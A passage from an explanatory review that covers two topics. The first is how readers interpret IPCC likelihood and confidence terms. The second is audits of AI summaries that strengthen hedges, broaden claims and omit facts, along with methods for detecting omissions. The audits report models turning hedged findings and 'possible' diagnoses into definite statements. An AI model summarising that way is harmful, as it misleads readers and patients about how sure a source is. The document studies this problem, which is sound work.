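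Printing a range in the text moved the median for "very likely" up to 90% and the median for "very unlikely" down to 17%. The share of people who put terms in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%. These are improvements, but 17% is still well above the official ceiling of 10%.

In 2014 Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger test, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised the results for an IPCC meeting on communication. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences. Half of the design copied the IPCC's practice, with words in the text and a table of definitions. In the other half, readers saw the range each time they saw the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The share of estimates that fell within the official range was roughly as follows:

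| Term | Word, with a separate table | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, readers took the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range with each term about doubled agreement for the two extreme terms and helped less with the milder ones. It also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for any summary that people will translate.

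Surprisingly, more than half of the estimates for every term fell outside its range, even though the range was on the screen. One possible reason is that a range such as "greater than 90%" is narrow, so an estimate of 88% counts as wrong. Some readers may also have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of estimating what the authors meant. Printing a range therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will adopt it.

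### Why the agreement figures differ

Published figures for how well readers agree with the IPCC's definitions vary a lot, from under 30% to over 50%. Lower ones exist too. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted, as the 2009 experiment shows on its own:

| What counts as agreement | Words only | Words and a table | Range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's whole range lies inside the official one | 6% | 14% | 22% with the official range, 39% with a narrower one |
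| The reader's best estimate lies inside the official range | 47% for these two groups together | (see left) | 59% for both kinds of range together |

The whole-range test is much stricter. A reader who thinks "likely" means about 75%, but could mean anything from 60% to 90%, fails it despite passing the best-estimate test.

The results also depend on which terms are tested and who is tested. The IPCC defines "more likely than not" as anything above 50%, which is hard to get wrong, so including it raises the average. In the words-only group, 13% of whole ranges agreed with the IPCC when that term was included and 6% when it was not. (The words-only and table figures in the top row both exclude it.) The 2014 averages, about 27% with a table and 40% with printed ranges, come from the four harder terms and from samples around the world, whereas the 2009 volunteers had answered an advertisement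 in a campus newsletter.

So a single figure such as "40% of readers understand the IPCC" means little. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. In both, readers did worst with words alone, a little better with a table, and better still with the range in the text. Budescu led both experiments and has long argued for printed ranges, so a similar result from an unconnected team would make the finding more convincing.

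### Changing the definitions to suit the readers

Another approach is to change the definitions to fit how readers already understand the terms. Budescu describes an attempt that used data from the same international survey. American participants had said what numbers they attached to the four terms in daily life, with no particular subject in mind. The researchers used these answers to choose cut-off points that would maximise agreement, then checked the new definitions against how Australian and British participants had interpreted the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of the interpretations agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own.

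The test was fair in that it used different people from those who supplied the definitions, but nobody understood the sentences any better. The researchers scored the same answers against new ranges. Because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrow and sit at the ends of the scale, wider ranges were bound to include more answers.

Wider ranges also have drawbacks. Budescu suggests 60–85% for "likely" as an example of a better default, with no overlap between terms. "Very likely" would then presumably start at about 85%, so IPCC authors would need a number or another word to express at least 90%. The same phrase would also have different meanings in reports from before and after the change. Even the fitted definitions did not match how about 60% of readers understood the terms, because readers disagreed too much for any single range to suit them all.

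Budescu's other recommendation, to print a range whenever one of the terms appears, avoids most of these problems. Authors could narrow the range when they knew more, for instance to "likely (65–75%)". The 2009 experiment suggests that readers would notice, since people who saw the narrower ranges gave "likely" a spread of 19 points on average, compared with 32 for people who saw the official range.

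A simpler weakness of a glossary is that readers have to open it. When researchers have offered people the definitions in a table or a tooltip (a box that appears when the cursor rests on a word), only about half have used them. The 2009 results suggest that getting more readers to consult the definitions wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Budescu and colleagues designed their table group to imitate a conscientious reader who has studied the definitions and can recheck them at any time, but only 14% of that group's ranges agreed fully with the IPCC's.

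### "Unlikely" and disagreement among scientists

Readers can understand the probability a term conveys and still wrongly infer that scientists disagree. Juanchich and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people on terms for low probabilities in climate science. "Unlikely" and "a small possibility" conveyed similar probabilities, but 48% of readers took "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagreed, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

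Directionality may explain the difference. Readers may take the negative phrase to mean that some scientists predicted the event and others rejected the prediction. This is awkward for the IPCC because every term in the bottom third of its scale is a form of "unlikely". When the IPCC wrote in 2007 that an abrupt change in a major system of Atlantic currents was very unlikely this century, it was reporting a low probability, but many readers may have thought that scientists disagreed.

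Printing "0–10%" after "very unlikely" might not help much, since the misunderstanding isn't about the number. Replacing the term with a positive phrase such as "a small possibility" can make people take more precautions than the risk warrants. If the source reports that scientists agree, it is probably safest to say that too, as in "Scientists largely agree that this is very unlikely (0–10%)."

### Confusing confidence with likelihood

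The IPCC's confidence scale includes agreement among scientists, so readers who take "unlikely" to mean that scientists disagree are in effect mistaking a statement about likelihood for one about confidence. It is just as natural to mistake a statement about confidence for one about likelihood, because outside the IPCC, "I'm fairly confident it will rain" and "it will probably rain" mean much the same thing.

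The IPCC's layout doesn't make it any easier to tell likelihood from confidence. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises a Summary for Policymakers in which general statements end with "high confidence" or "medium confidence" in brackets and no numbers. Its author writes that this "just seems like saying, 'we think that'". One passage states that more warming increases "the likelihood of severe, pervasive, and irreversible impacts", so readers have to distinguish the likelihood described in the finding from the authors' confidence in that finding.

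The IPCC's own experts also have trouble with the vocabulary. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the group on physical science mostly used likelihood in the fourth report, while the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. The group on cutting emissions used neither and reported only its ratings of evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance was meant to make the groups consistent. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) examined three further IPCC reports and how their authors interpreted the rules. Critics had already said that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. Janzwood found that the marked growth in the use of confidence terms had continued.

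Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts from several disciplines who had written for the IPCC. The experts gave likelihood terms wider probability ranges when they appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Under the official rules, the likelihood term alone sets the range, so the confidence level shouldn't change it.

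But the experts have reason to read "medium confidence" as a hint that the stated range may be too narrow, because confidence and precision trade off. A scientist predicting sea level rise at a port can be more confident in "20 to 100 cm" than in "50 to 60 cm", because the wider range is harder to get wrong. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend a proposal to build this trade-off into the IPCC's language, with a mathematical model that links probability ranges to levels of confidence. Their critics advise the IPCC against adopting it. Since specialists still disagree about how probability and confidence fit together, ordinary readers are unlikely to work it out from a pair of labels.

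### Lessons for AI summaries

None of these experiments involved AI summaries, so we can only infer how their results apply to them. The participants also read one sentence at a time and answered a question about each, so they paid more attention than most readers give a summary. The benefits of any format could well be smaller in everyday reading.

When a source defines its probability words, an AI summary should print the number beside the word, as in "very likely (90–100%)". This adds a few characters, and it worked better in the experiments than every alternative tested. The number should come only from the source's own definition, so an AI system shouldn't add the IPCC's range to a medical paper's "likely". A system that combines several sources has to be especially careful, because they may define the same word differently, or one may not define it at all.

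A glossary, link or tooltip is a poor place for the only copy of that number. Many readers won't open it, and the definitions are lost when someone pastes a few sentences of the summary into an email.

The confusion between confidence and likelihood is probably the hardest problem to avoid, because an AI summary can add a further kind of doubt, about whether the summary is faithful to the report. If a summary of an IPCC report ends a sentence with "(medium confidence)", the reader can't tell whether this is the IPCC authors' rating of the finding or the AI system's rating of its own summary. A clearer summary would say "The IPCC's authors have medium confidence in this finding" and put any doubt about the summary in a separate sentence, such as "This figure comes from a scanned table and may contain a reading error." An experiment could test whether readers would then keep the two apart.

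An AI system might also add its own ratings. Skea and colleagues hold that AI cannot assign the IPCC's confidence or likelihood terms, because that takes human judgment about the evidence. They add that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. "Cannot" is a strong claim about a technology that changes this fast, and the IPCC has not endorsed the briefing. But when the source already contains ratings, a summary only has to copy them, including any "medium confidence" that looks like clutter.

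## What happens to a source's hedges when AI systems summarise it

Copying "may" or "medium confidence" from a source adds almost no length to a summary. Researchers test whether AI systems keep such hedges by comparing how certain or broad the source and the AI version sound. Three large audits, covering scientific findings, hospital records and research papers, all found that models tend to make claims stronger or broader than they were in the source. The audits' figures for how often this happens vary widely, partly because they count different things.

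### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues measure certainty distortion across a set of rewrites by the share that sound more or less certain than their sources. They split that share into increases and decreases.

It is hard to measure how certain a text sounds. Older software scores one text at a time, from 0 to 1, and barely separates texts near the top of the scale. One such program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a certain disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The model isn't told which text is the original. It rates which one states the main finding more confidently, using five options from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Because models can favour a text for its position, each pair is compared twice,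 once in each order. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as unchanged.

The researchers first tested the judge on pairs where they knew the answer. An early version detected 99 of 100 sentences they had made less certain and 91 of 100 they had made more certain. It also flagged a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that should have sounded equally certain, so some of the changes it finds in real rewrites are probably false alarms.

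They then compared the judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The people agreed with one another only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the judge is a better guide to average opinion than one randomly chosen person. But when people disagree this much, many pairs have no clear right answer.

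### How often models change the certainty

The main experiment used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as if for the *New York Times*. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences too, and put them into plain language for patients. The figures are the percentage of rewrites in which the certainty changed:

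| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The paraphrasing results are more surprising, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. In one paraphrase, a finding that workplace culture "appears to" influence antibiotic prescribing became a statement that it does.

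Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences. A hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, which could by itself produce this imbalance. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the 100 least certain scientific findings with the 100 most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, but only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones sound less certain.

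Rewriting single sentences is a poor test of summarising, so the researchers also gave the models 500 whole abstracts to paraphrase or to summarise in one sentence. The judge first matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the new text. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but the changes were much more one-sided. Increases were 3.1 times as common as decreases for GPT-5.4 nano and 11.3 times as common for Claude Haiku 4.5. In whole X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human ratings, so these figures are less reliable. They also cover only claims that appear in the new text, so a hedged claim that a model drops altogether does not count as a distortion.

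Larger models were not reliably better. For news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano (46.1% against 44.3%). AI companies have since released stronger models, which could give different results.

Repeated rewriting can make a text sound more and more certain, so a summary of a summary may lose more of the source's hedges than the first summary did. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain of paraphrases, "there could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per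 word as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to weaken or remove, but this may not fully explain the difference.

### How large the changes are

A figure like 75% includes every rewrite that the judge found even slightly more or less certain. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" verdicts, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. An older scoring program detected changes in 29% to 42% of the same news rewrites. The direction of the error is better established than its frequency, because four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it even when only the "clearly" verdicts were counted.

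Not every slight change matters to readers. Adams and colleagues found that, in headlines, "might" reads the same as "may", while "can" reads as stronger. The audit doesn't show which edits are harmful, because its participants only said which of two texts sounded more confident. Nobody measured what readers believed after seeing just one of the texts, which is how people normally read a summary.

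### Hedges in hospital records

In a hospital, a lost hedge can affect treatment. A doctor might order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but prescribe antibiotics for "pneumonia". For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. They used software to find 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and the phrase showing how certain the writer was about it. Each pair belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, impossible to determine, or something to check for.

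Three models wrote a short handoff summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues calculated two retention rates. The first is the share of conditions that the new text mentions at all. The second is the share of those mentioned conditions that keep their original level of certainty. They ran everything twice, the second time with extra instructions that included not turning hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives both rates without and then with those instructions:

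| Task and model | Conditions mentioned | Certainty kept, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% |
| Patient, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% |
| Patient, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% |
| Patient, gpt-oss-120b | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% |

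Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all the original pairs that the summaries kept intact. This share was 11% to 24% without the extra instructions and 16% to 42% with them. The second rate is the fairer test of how models treat hedges, because a short summary has to leave some conditions out. By that measure, the patient versions did worse than the handoff summaries, although patients are less able than doctors to notice a missing "possible".

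When a model changed the certainty, it usually removed the doubt altogether. For models without the extra instructions, Du and colleagues classed 38% to 45% of the mentioned conditions as definite statements that had lost their original hedging phrase, and only about 1% to 2% as more hedged. All the outputs scored at least 82% on BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity between texts, so a developer relying on it would have missed these changes.

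These figures may exaggerate the problem. More than a third of the pairs (3,233) are at the "certainly absent" level, with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Removing "no evidence of" would leave a statement that the patient has pneumonia, and it's hard to believe that models reverse diagnoses so often. More likely, the software missed reworded denials. If it searched the new texts for the same list of phrases, as it seems to have done, it would have counted "you do not have pneumonia" as a loss. The software also made mistakes with the original documents. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found 82% correct.

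### Claims that become broader

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate a finding, as "The drug may help people fall asleep" would in the sleep-drug example. Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this kind of change. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a generic claim, described past results in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

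The odds of a broad conclusion were, on average across all ten models, twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract, but the models differed widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 did not already have a broad conclusion. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of those 80 in its summaries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14.

The strangest result came from asking for accuracy. One version of the request told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and across the models it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts each model broadened:

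| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking for accuracy may backfire in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does. That is speculation, and the effect varied by model. DeepSeek accounts for much of it in this table, and Claude improved. When Belem and colleagues added "Do not hallucinate" to their instructions, certainty distortion fell slightly. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right, but together they give no reason to expect that a general request for accuracy will help.

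Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to broaden claims more than older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 and the Claude models as exceptions. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the audit on 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how language models, scientists and laypeople judge scientific conclusions. The models rated generics more highly than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human participants clearly disliked them. It is therefore plausible that models released since the audit still broaden claims, but judging sentences is a different task from writing summaries.

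Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that whether a broader claim is an error depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree. They say that generics can make science easier to follow and are sometimes justified by the evidence, and they didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. They judged the summaries by faithfulness to the source, which is the right standard for someone who has asked only for a summary.

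### Comparison with human writers

People overstate research too, so it matters whether AI systems do it more. Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on news sentences that human writers had published about the same 397 findings. The judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news rewrites.

The comparison isn't controlled. The journalists were writing whole articles, with editors and other information to draw on, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to imitate the *New York Times*. The choice of pairs probably also favours the journalists. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated as closely matching the original information, which would tend to exclude the journalists' least faithful sentences.

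Peters and Chin-Yee made a better-matched comparison, using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) summarised the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. But these experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office trying to attract attention might have done no better than the models.

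### Possible causes

One explanation is that models have learned to write like science journalists, who normally use confident verbs. The news rewrites fit this explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often opened with phrases like "Researchers have discovered", and their distortion rates rose by 27 and 15 points when the task changed from paraphrasing to news. But it can't explain why both models changed the certainty of about half the findings when they were only paraphrasing.

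Summaries also lose hedges because they are shorter than the source. Hedges take up space, and a sentence usually still makes sense without them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original length, so shortening is not the only cause.

Compression doesn't always make a text more assertive. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarise 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained false or misleading claims. Words expressing certainty and words expressing doubt both became rarer. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from about 4.6 per hundred words to 0.9, while formal ones such as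 "it is considered that" became slightly more common. The summaries read more like polished explanations than like someone talking. A second model then tried to identify the misleading videos. It missed one of the 64 when given the full transcripts and 32 when given only the summaries. The reader was a model, not a person, and the summaries had lost much besides hedges, but the experiment shows that a summary can make a dubious source look respectable without adding words that express certainty.

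A third possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters like confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bias towards certainty appeared after this training, but that work concerned answering questions, where a model expresses its own uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview, broadened claims less than most of the other new models. One unfinished model is weak evidence, particularly as finished Claude models did as well or better. None of these audits tested the explanation directly by giving a model the same rewriting task before and after preference training.

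Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and largely ruled this out. They asked the models how far they agreed with each finding and found almost no relation between the answers and the changes in certainty.

The models seem able to recognise hedges. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a short passage and asked how certain the writer was about one condition, it chose the right one of five certainty levels 78% of the time. It was weakest at telling "probable" from "possible". In its summaries, however, it kept the right level for fewer than half of the conditions it mentioned, so it apparently recognises many hedges that it then fails to carry over.

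### Asking a model to keep the hedges

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to keep a source's hedges. In Du and colleagues' experiment, adding this and other instructions raised the share of conditions with the right certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. The other instructions were to add nothing and to stay close to the original level of detail, so the one about hedges may account for only part of the improvement.

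Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time, ending with "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all the instructions in place, the average share of changed sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The final instruction also removed most of the bias towards greater certainty.

The full instructions removed the bias but left most of the errors. Out of 100 paraphrased findings, the models had originally made about 27 more certain and 24 less certain. With the full instructions, they made about 19 more certain and 21 less certain, so about two in five still misstated how sure the source was. A developer who looked only at the average would think the problem was solved, because the errors nearly cancel out. For example, if a summary changes one trial's "may work" to "works" and another's "works" to "may work", its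 average certainty matches that of the sources even though both statements are wrong.

Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, is also unreliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. But Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion in every model they tried, mostly by making claims sound more certain. A developer who set the temperature to 0 might therefore get narrower claims with fewer hedges.

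Since the errors occur sentence by sentence, a remedy probably has to check each sentence. Belem and colleagues suggest having a checker compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the certainty, but they didn't test this. Their own judge could be the checker, but it sometimes reports differences between equally certain sentences, so it would also reject some faithful rewrites.

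## How much AI summaries leave out and how omissions are detected

AI systems often leave claims out altogether, in addition to changing how certain they sound. In Du and colleagues' audit, summaries written without extra instructions omitted roughly half of the medical conditions in the hospital records. Some of those conditions were probably trivial, but others may have been the ones the next doctor most needed to know about.

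Omissions are harder to detect than errors. A reader who doubts the "11 minutes" in the sleep-drug summary can look for the figure in the trial report, but wouldn't know from the summary to look for dizziness. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the source and decide whether each point belonged in the summary. A summary should leave out most of a long document, so the checker needs to know who will read the summary and why to judge which omissions matter.

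### Coverage and its weights

Coverage is the share of the source's relevant points that the summary carries. If point i has a weight wᵢ for its importance, and cᵢ is 1 when the summary carries the point and 0 when it doesn't, then:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

The sleep-drug summary was "The drug helps people fall asleep 11 minutes faster over 12 weeks." It includes the length of the trial (point 2), the shorter time to fall asleep (point 3) and the size of the gain (point 4). If all ten points count equally, its coverage is 30%.

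For the 70-year-old reader, the lack of anyone over 65 (point 6) and the dizziness (point 7) matter more than the rest. If each of these counts triple, the weights add up to 14 and coverage falls to 3 out of 14, or 21%. A different sentence of similar length would do much better by that standard:

| Summary | Points carried | Equal weights | Older reader's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug helps people fall asleep 11 minutes faster over 12 weeks." | 2, 3, 4 | 30% | 21% |
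| "In a 12-week trial with nobody over 65, 14% left the drug group because of dizziness, against 3% on placebo." | 2, 6, 7 | 30% | 50% |

The second sentence doesn't mention that the drug helps sleep, and few readers would accept it as a summary of the trial. Its high score means the weights undervalue the benefit, and a person has to notice and correct this because the formula can't.

The scorer also has to decide what counts as covering a point. The summary turned "may shorten" into "helps", so a strict scorer would reject point 3, which lowers coverage to 20% with equal weights and 14% with the older reader's weights. Coverage also depends on how the scorer divides up the source. Splitting point 7 into one point for the drug and another for the placebo would make the unweighted score 3 out of 11. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing two summaries of the same source against the same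 list, but 30% coverage of a drug trial and 30% coverage of a court judgment are hardly comparable.

### Checking a list of key facts

The most direct way to find omissions is to list the facts a good summary should include and check the summary for each one. A person or a language model writes the list, and the checker is often an entailment model, which is software that tests whether one text implies another.

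An overly literal checker will report some omissions that no reader would mind. If the sleep-drug summary had said "adults aged 18 to 40", the checker might still mark the absence of anyone over 65 as omitted. A lenient checker will miss some omissions that matter. It might accept "some participants left early" as covering point 7, although the phrase omits the reason they left.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested several omission checkers on pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one lacked a certain fact. They scored each checker by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that lacks its fact than to a randomly chosen one that has it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. The best checker, an entailment model, scored only 0.640. A version that combined an entailment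 model with a yes-or-no verdict from a language model scored 0.622.

These results are poor for a task that sounds easy, but the checkers were small open models, and some were simplified versions of published methods. A leading 2026 model would probably be better at detecting whether a given fact is present.

A stronger checker doesn't solve the problem of writing the list. If the same model writes both the summary and the list, it may overlook the same fact both times. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes two of medical researchers' attempts to estimate importance directly. MED-OMIT takes the facts from a conversation between doctor and patient and weights each missing one by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. CARE has language models rate every sentence of the source for importance and coverage. MED-OMIT's approach is appealing because it ties the weight of a fact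 to a decision, but the weights are only as good as the simulation. *OmitEHR* also cites evidence that language models often disagree with physicians about which information is relevant.

### Asking questions

Another method uses questions instead of a list of facts. A person or model writes them from the source, and a model tries to answer them using only the summary. The questions it can't answer point to omissions.

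Models can often answer questions about a source without seeing its summary. *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity* (2026) describes a system that cuts episodes of a series down to short video summaries. A model that had the summary answered 96% of the questions about the episode correctly. Without any video, it still answered 69% correctly, perhaps because it already knew the story or could guess from the wording. The summary therefore accounts for at most 27 percentage points of the score, which is still a good result because the largest possible gain was 31. The few wrong answers concerned finer details of key events that the edit had left out, which suggests that the questions can reveal omissions when the model can't guess the answers.

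A model asked whether the drug in the sleep-drug summary made anyone dizzy might guess yes because sleeping pills often do, and the test would then miss the most important omission. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the model reply that the summary doesn't give the answer, and by running the quiz without the summary, as in the video test. However, a quiz can only detect omissions that its questions cover.

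### Learning what matters from experts' summaries

Lin and colleagues avoid asking a model what is important. Hospital doctors have written summaries for decades, and each one is a record of what a doctor thought worth including. OmitEHR learns from these choices. It works on the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of a patient's stay, in four steps:

1. The researchers took 5,000 admissions in which a clinician had written the summary, from before language models were in wide use. A language model compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the clinician's summary. It judged that the summary stated 5.9% of them directly, reflected 30.5% indirectly and did not use the rest.
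2. They trained a smaller model to predict these labels from a sentence and its context. Its prediction is the sentence's salience, the probability that a clinician would have included its content.
3. For a new patient, the trained model ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. Any sentence it doesn't cover becomes a candidate omission.

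The researchers compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which a language model rated the importance of every sentence. Both systems examined the same 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed each system's top ten candidates for every summary, without knowing which system had produced each one.

| | OmitEHR | Language model rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
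| Candidates that both clinicians confirmed | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Past decisions by doctors were clearly a better guide to importance than the language model's ratings, at least when the model was GPT-5-mini. OmitEHR was also cheaper. It checked each summary in under 20 seconds for 3 to 13 cents, so cost is no reason for a hospital to skip the check.

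The two clinicians agreed on only about half of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that either of them confirmed. Each candidate came with a short language-model explanation of how the sentence fitted into the patient's stay, which may have made some candidates look more important than they were. The researchers didn't mix in any sentences that were plainly unimportant or already in the summary, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed those.

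Because OmitEHR learns from experts, it will learn that anything doctors routinely leave out doesn't belong. American drug labels, for example, tend to omit the doubts of the FDA's own reviewers, so a detector trained on those labels would never flag their absence. Its weights would also reflect what the labels' writers thought worth saying, which may differ from what a 70-year-old with poor sleep wants to know.

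### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi and colleagues reason that a summary containing a fact should depend on that fact. Their method changes the fact in the source and measures whether the existing summary becomes less probable.

In one of their examples, a source states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, and the altered version says two thirds. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is after each version. If the summary S consists of T tokens (words or pieces of words), s₁ to s_T, its average log-likelihood given a source X is:

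ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the altered source, the quantity of interest is the drop:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a drop near zero suggests an omission. Suppose someone changes the sleep-drug report's "11 minutes" to "17 minutes". The summary's "11" no longer matches the report. If the probability of that word falls from 0.9 to 0.01 and the other words' probabilities don't change, then Δ is the natural logarithm of 90 divided by the summary's 12 words, or about 0.37. If someone instead changes the dropout rate for dizziness from 14% to 4%, the summary's probability stays the same, because no word in it depends on that figure.

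The researchers tested the method on 80 matched pairs, each a meeting summary and a copy with one fact deleted. The deleted facts included reasons for decisions, qualifications and quantities. With one replacement per fact, four open models scored between 0.713 and 0.779. Averaging over up to three replacements raised the scores to between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best entailment checker. When the researchers assigned the replacements to the wrong pairs, the scores fell to about 0.54, so the scores depend on the particular fact.

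The method also responds to wording. Rewriting the source sentence without changing its meaning altered the summary's likelihood too. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores with one replacement fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, not far above guessing. This is a serious weakness because AI summaries usually reword their sources, so a summary that states a fact in new words could look much like one that omits it. Deleting the fact from the source also worked about as well as replacing it, so choosing the alternatives carefully may not add much.

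The method also requires someone to choose beforehand which fact to check. The makers of the sleep-drug summary could use it to find that dizziness was missing, but only if they already suspected that dizziness mattered.

### Omissions in medical summaries

Clinicians who check AI summaries usually find more omissions than inventions. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues (2026), in which clinicians read 147 AI summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations (statements the record didn't support). Williams and colleagues (2025) found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

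Kahl and colleagues' figures work out to about one omission for every three summaries. OmitEHR's reviewers confirmed 5.6 per summary, or 2.8 counting only those that both reviewers confirmed. The studies used different AI systems and kinds of summary, which may explain part of the gap, but how the clinicians searched probably matters too. Kahl and colleagues relied on manual review, while the OmitEHR reviewers only judged candidates that software had found. Manual reviewers may miss many omissions, or people may agree too easily when software suggests one. The lack of control sentences makes it hard to say which effect is larger.

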